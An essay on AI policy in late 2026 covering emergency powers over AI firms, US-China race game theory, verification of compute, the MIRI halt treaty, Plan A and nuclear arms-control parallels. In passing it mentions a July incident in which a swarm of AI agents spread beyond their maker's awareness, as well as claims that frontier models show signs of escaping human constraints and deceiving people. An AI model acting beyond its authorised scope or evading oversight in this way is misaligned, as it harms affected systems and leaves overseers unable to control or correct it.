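All four laws followed a disaster that nobody could deny. Without one, Congress can wait indefinitely, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described "political intransigence" in Washington even after the industry's warnings in September. The Patriot Act also passed quickly because officials already had many of its provisions ready. The AI bills of 2026 could provide ready-made provisions in the same way. Improving them now is worthwhile because whatever draft is available when a crisis comes may well become law with little scrutiny.

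### Abuse of emergency powers

Acting quickly also carries risks. A section of the Patriot Act let investigators obtain business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. The government secretly relied on it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never allowed this. Congress had set 16 of the act's surveillance powers to expire, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

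In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American company to receive that label. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the June controls again restricted a company the administration disliked, with no published criteria. This doesn't prove that the security concern was a pretext, and the government did restrict OpenAI's model two weeks later. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the controls were justified.

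Even people who favor strong oversight objected. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes officials for choosing the fastest and least accountable instrument they had. Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives who had supported Trump's promise of deregulation told Politico that his improvised controls were worse than anything Biden had proposed. Officials who can choose a company's customers can also reward their friends, and the favored status of "trusted partner" later became valuable. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes the uncertainty around the program.

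Having no emergency power is dangerous too. If a swarm of agents like the one in July were spreading through hospital networks and its maker hesitated, officials would need to act within hours. They would have to rely on the company's goodwill, break the law, or stretch an old statute as they did in June.

Opponents can fairly reply that a company has some chance of defeating a doubtful order in court, and would have much less chance against one that Congress had authorized. So a new power is an improvement only if it is narrow. The safeguards that seem most useful are these:

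- **A short life that only Congress can extend.** An official might be able to stop a system for 72 hours, and for 14 days with a judge's approval. After that the order would lapse unless Congress voted to continue it. Under the National Emergencies Act, by contrast, an emergency continues unless Congress can overcome a veto.
- **Fast review by a court that can see secret evidence.** Judges already review secret applications for surveillance. The company should be able to present its side, which the target of a surveillance order usually can't.
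- **A published standard that applies to every company.** If one model's hacking ability justifies an order, officials should have to explain why a rival's equally capable model doesn't.
- **A power to stop a system and nothing more.** Officials could not use it to take a model over, change its answers or decide who may buy it.

With these limits, a mistaken order would interrupt a company's service to its customers for three days, or for 14 if a judge made the same mistake. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and no judge had to approve them. The limits also make the power unsuitable for pacing research over several years. That would need an ordinary law and a regulator with settled procedures.

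## Whether rival countries would hold back, and how anyone could check

Before the United States or China decides how far to slow its own AI companies, it has to guess what the other will do.

### The race as a payoff table

Suppose the United States and China each choose between slowing AI down and racing. The scores below are invented. Higher is better, and the American score comes first.

| | China slows | China races |
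|---|---|---|
| US slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China slows, the US scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If China races, the US scores 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and score 1 when they could have scored 3 by both slowing. AI companies within a country face the same problem, but a government can impose a rule on all of them, and nobody can do that to two great powers.

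Reliable checking can make holding back the better choice. Suppose both countries agree to slow down, and each will start racing again as soon as it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats then scores 4 if it gets away with it and 1 if it doesn't. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *q*, the cheat's average score is *q* + 4(1 − *q*), which is less than the 3 it would score by holding back whenever *q* is above one-third. Inspectors can therefore miss a good deal of cheating and still leave a country better off complying. But they have to catch it quickly, because catching a country after it has won makes no difference.

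The table also assumes that winning the race is better than a shared slowdown. A leader who thinks the winner would lose control of its own AI would give winning a lower value. If that value is 2 instead of 4, slowing becomes the best response to a rival that slows, although racing is still the best response to one that races. A country should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to slow down. Convincing a rival government that AI is dangerous might therefore help as much as inspecting its data centers.

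### How far ahead the United States is

A country with a lead can slow down somewhat without losing it. *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September Trump put the American lead at roughly a year. Amodei thinks it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. IFP forecasts that Chinese organizations could widely deploy models as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which implies a gap of almost nine months.

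These estimates agree fairly well, but they don't all measure the same thing. A comparison of public models misses any models that American companies use internally but haven't released. Matching an existing model is also easier than building a better one, so a company that catches up in six months might not take the lead a month later.

The gap in chips is probably longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy with a license. Earlier that week, the Commerce Department tightened its controls, including those on overseas data centers where Chinese organizations can rent computing power.

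Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days. If China kept its present speed, that delay would use up about a third of a 12-month lead, or more than two-thirds of a six-month one. A one-year pause would use up either lead entirely.

But China might also slow down if American progress slowed, because its companies learn partly from American ones. They can read published research, and they can use distillation to copy American models. IFP takes distillation seriously enough to want four federal agencies and Congress to help companies prevent it. If an American delay of *D* months also delays China by a fraction *f* of that time, the US loses only *D* × (1 − *f*) months of its lead. If *f* is one-half, a one-year pause shortens the lead by six months.

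This is a good reason not to assume that China gains a month on the United States for every month of American restraint. It is a weaker argument for a long pause, because Chinese companies would eventually run out of American advances to copy and have to make their own discoveries, and they have capable researchers. Amodei supports both preventing distillation and slowing American development, but these policies are in tension. Preventing distillation would put Chinese companies further behind, but an American slowdown would then slow them less.

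### Whether one country can gain enough time

Amodei's November outline is mainly about American law and rarely mentions other countries. Lifland, who replied for the AI Futures Project the next day, took this to mean that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would be enough to make the risks "very small", though he noted that Amodei never says so outright.

The AI Futures Project thinks researchers need many years, not one or two, to learn with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Suppose the work takes five years and the American lead is one year. Slowing down alone would gain at most one of the five years before China caught up, or two if China shared half of the delay. The US would need China's cooperation for the rest. If the work takes only one year, the US could just manage alone, and Amodei's plan would make sense. But nobody knows how long the work will take, and his plan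 is risky because it works only if the problem turns out to be easy.

The AI Futures Project wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the US is serious. American diplomats would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Meanwhile, the US government would look for ways to slow China down.

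A US pause would be a convincing sign that American warnings about AI are sincere, because it would give up some of the country's lead. Chinese officials may suspect that the warnings are a trick to hold China back, but a government playing such a trick would hardly stop its own companies first. However, Chinese negotiators would benefit from every extra month of talks, since their companies would be catching up. A fixed end date would limit this problem. A three-month pause would shorten the US lead by at most about three months, and both sides would know when the offer ran out. Amodei's main objection, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, is a strong argument against a pause with no end date but applies much less to a short, fixed one.

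### What the two governments have agreed

Within five months of Reif's article, the US and China began the kind of dialogue he had asked for. Trump and Xi agreed to it when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first session in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

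After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what the two sides would tell each other. By mid-November, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

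The channel could still be valuable. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. But someone has to know about the incident first, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July.

Bessent also said in a speech before the Shenzhen summit that he wants the two countries to share their methods for testing models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit, on November 19, Xi called for the two countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent described the most concrete result the next day, saying both sides had agreed that neither should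 launch a major military operation without human involvement.

That promise is sensible, but outsiders would find it very hard to check, because an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is still technically involved. The promise also has little to do with a takeoff, since neither country has agreed to limit the training of models or the speed of research.

AI is among the harder subjects for the United States and China to agree on. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that farm trade was easier to agree on and that early results there could build trust. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new American chip controls would test the truce. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

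### Whether China wants to slow down

The best recent evidence about Chinese thinking is a November 16 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

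Qing Yuan also complains that "certain countries" have repeatedly imposed export controls and formed exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. According to the essay, this has eroded the trust the great powers would need to control military AI or assess risks together. China would therefore probably want the US to relax its chip controls as part of any deal. This is awkward for Amodei and IFP, who want both talks and tighter controls.

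The essay doesn't commit any Chinese company to delaying a model. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects other encouraging evidence, including a Chinese expert's warning about models that deceive people and the creation of a Chinese AI safety association. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, so it has a reason to look for good news. Warnings require very little from a government, and a Chinese rule that held back a leading Chinese model would be much better evidence.

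### Calls for a wider agreement

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, supported by independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That would be very fast for the UN. The *Qiushi* essay, which also favors a role for the UN, notes that countries often need several years to agree on a single technical standard. Trump opposes global regulation, and the US and China can each veto any binding Security Council measure.

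Smaller groups can move faster, but they may leave out the countries that matter most. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to warn one another of serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The warnings could be useful to the companies that signed, but the Paris Call does not change the incentives in a race between the US and China.

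### Ways to check on another country

A government can't prosecute another country for keeping false records, so each side needs evidence it can trust even if the other is lying.

Training a frontier AI model leaves a lot of physical evidence. It takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies know how to make, and the data centers that hold them are large and use a great deal of electricity.

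| Method | What it could reveal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Who has enough for a large training run | The US licenses some exports; there is no world register |
| Satellite images and power use | Where the large data centers are | Available now |
| Visits to data centers | Whether the declared chips are there | Proposed |
| Records of computing work | Whether chips trained a model or served customers | Companies keep logs; tamper-proof versions are experimental |
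| Controls built into chips | Whether a chip is doing forbidden work | Early research |
| Spying, interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and secret research | Available now, with uncertain coverage |

A government can use existing methods to check on a rival without the rival's permission. These methods can show that a large data center exists, but usually not what its chips are doing. Inspectors would need physical access or equipment that both sides trusted to find that out.

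Checking a data center's records is easier than finding a hidden data center. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the jobs in the log. If 1 percent of the entries were false and rerunning them always exposed them, inspectors who sampled 300 jobs would catch at least one false entry with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. A sample of 41 would raise the probability above the one-third threshold in the payoff example. But inspectors can't sample jobs from a data center they don't know about, so a cheating country would do better to hide the chips than to falsify the log.

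IFP proposes that CAISI and the industry lead a consortium to build and deploy prototypes of the missing tools. The consortium would set up test hardware for government, companies and nonprofits to share, hold prize competitions for better methods, and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data center. Two federal research agencies would fund longer-term work, and the Commerce Department would track where American chips are sold. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing that don't depend on anyone's cooperation. IFP also wants American officials to use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures together.

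These are proposals, but the US could begin nearly all of them before China agreed to anything. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) also favor early investment, arguing that research now would reduce the cost and the security worries later. They describe workable ways to check some kinds of agreement, but are more pessimistic about detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons. Trump and Xi's promise about human involvement falls roughly into that category.

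Security worries are a serious obstacle to inspections. An inspector with enough access to rule out secret training may also learn how a company designs its models or which intelligence agencies it serves. Each country would suspect, with some reason, that the other's inspectors were spying.

### A treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote a complete draft treaty in November 2025. The US and China would lead it through an executive council and try to bring in every other country. Lifland lists it as one of two deals the US should try to negotiate.

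The draft limits the number of operations anyone may use to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the work. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, and below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. People could keep using existing models.

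Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 16 together would reach the lower limit in about 18 days and the upper one in about five years. Governments would look for unregistered chips by tracing sales, watching power consumption, questioning whistleblowers and demanding inspections of suspicious sites.

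The most controversial part is a ban on research that would make general AI models more capable. Scher and colleagues dislike the idea but consider it necessary, because the number of operations needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for three years, work that would first have taken 16 hidden chips five years would take them about ten weeks. They also cite an estimate that a single discovery, the transformer design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Enforcement would rely on the small number of people with the necessary skills. There are probably thousands or tens of thousands of them, and officials could interview them.

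If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting its project in other ways, which Scher and colleagues leave largely unspecified. If these include attacks on data centers, enforcing the treaty against a nuclear power could be as dangerous as some of the things it is meant to prevent. The halt would end once researchers had built up a record of success over several years and there was a consensus that alignment methods worked, which might take decades.

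Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't have the political will for this, and that the US would be giving up its lead. They suggest reaching the full treaty in stages, beginning with transparency. The draft controls training much more than inference because it assumes countries would stop before anyone had AI that could automate much of AI research. If such AI already existed, they write, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would take more intrusive inspections. The draft's assumption seems less safe than it did a year ago, because Claude was already leading 26 percent of the work of building Anthropic's models by August 2026.

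### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* tells a story about another agreement, called Plan A, and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, and every country could check what the others were doing. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan, report that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. The first checking equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and it would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center. For a $10 billion data center, that is $10 million to $100 million, which seems cheap.

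If the world had 20 million advanced chips, the remaining 1 percent would be 200,000, nearly twice as many as OpenAI used to train one of its 2026 models. A cheating country would have to gather them in one place without anyone noticing. The plan's supporters answer that a secret project with smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the projects everyone could see. This answer works for Plan A because development would continue in the open, only more slowly. It works less well for the MIRI treaty, because everyone else would have stopped and a slow secret project could still come first.

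Plan A is also designed to discourage countries from quitting. Companies would have to publish their research, so nobody could keep a breakthrough secret. Each country would put its newest computers on territory the other could reach, so a country that broke the agreement would risk losing the machines it needed to win. Neither government seems likely to accept this soon, since both now spend so much on keeping chips and data centers under their own control.

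Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that no amount of checking removes the need for trust. Each country would have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, whoever settles disputes, and the other country's first declaration of what it owns. Checking can reveal violations, but it can't give a country a reason to stay in the agreement after its leaders or relative power change. He adds that, by the plan's own assessment, many of the essential systems don't exist yet.

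He is right that "trustless" is the wrong word. But in the payoff example, inspectors needed to catch cheating only a little more than a third of the time to deter it, and countries have kept agreements without fully trusting each other. His second point is harder to answer. If one country came to believe that it could win quickly and safely, its payoff from racing would rise, and the same level of inspection might no longer deter it.

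### The comparison with nuclear arms control

Supporters of an AI treaty often point to the agreements between the US and the Soviet Union. That history suggests that enemies can accept inspections, but that getting there can take decades. In June 1946, the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy, with inspectors who could go anywhere. The Soviet Union refused. In 1963 the two countries banned most nuclear tests but left out underground ones, partly because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow each year. Their first agreement to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites to check compliance. They didn't sign an arms treaty that let each side's inspectors visit the other's missile bases until December 1987, 41 years after Baruch's proposal.

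An agreement on AI might not take 41 years, because negotiators can copy methods that took decades to invent. China has also admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants since joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and those plants are ordinary businesses, as most data centers are. But the breakthrough of 1987 came more from a change of Soviet leader than from better equipment, and nobody can schedule such a change. All six of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to match the best human researchers during 2027.

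The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so a single missile of that class proved cheating, and inspectors didn't have to count how many were left. For the same reason, a complete stop to large training runs would be easier to check than a rule that allowed each country a certain amount of research.

Chips resemble uranium more than they resemble missiles. Chips and uranium are both hard to make and have peaceful uses, and inspectors can count them. This is the strongest part of the comparison, but inspectors can miss what a country hides. During the 1980s, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq secretly worked on a bomb. After inspectors discovered this in 1991, their agency asked countries for wider access, including to undeclared sites. An AI agreement would need that kind of access from the start.

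The comparison fails in several ways. The computing needed for a given AI ability has been falling by two-thirds every year, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb, so a chip limit that is safe today may not be safe in three years. Inspectors could measure missiles as they left a factory by train, but someone can copy a finished AI model to a pocket-sized drive and carry it past them. A few hidden missiles would have made little difference when each side had thousands. But if a small lead in AI can become a permanent one, as Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" implies, a little cheating could matter a great deal.

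In another respect, AI may be easier to restrain than missiles. A country that secretly built more missiles could expect to keep control of them, but if Scher and colleagues are right, one that secretly built a superintelligence would endanger itself along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have much less reason to cheat.
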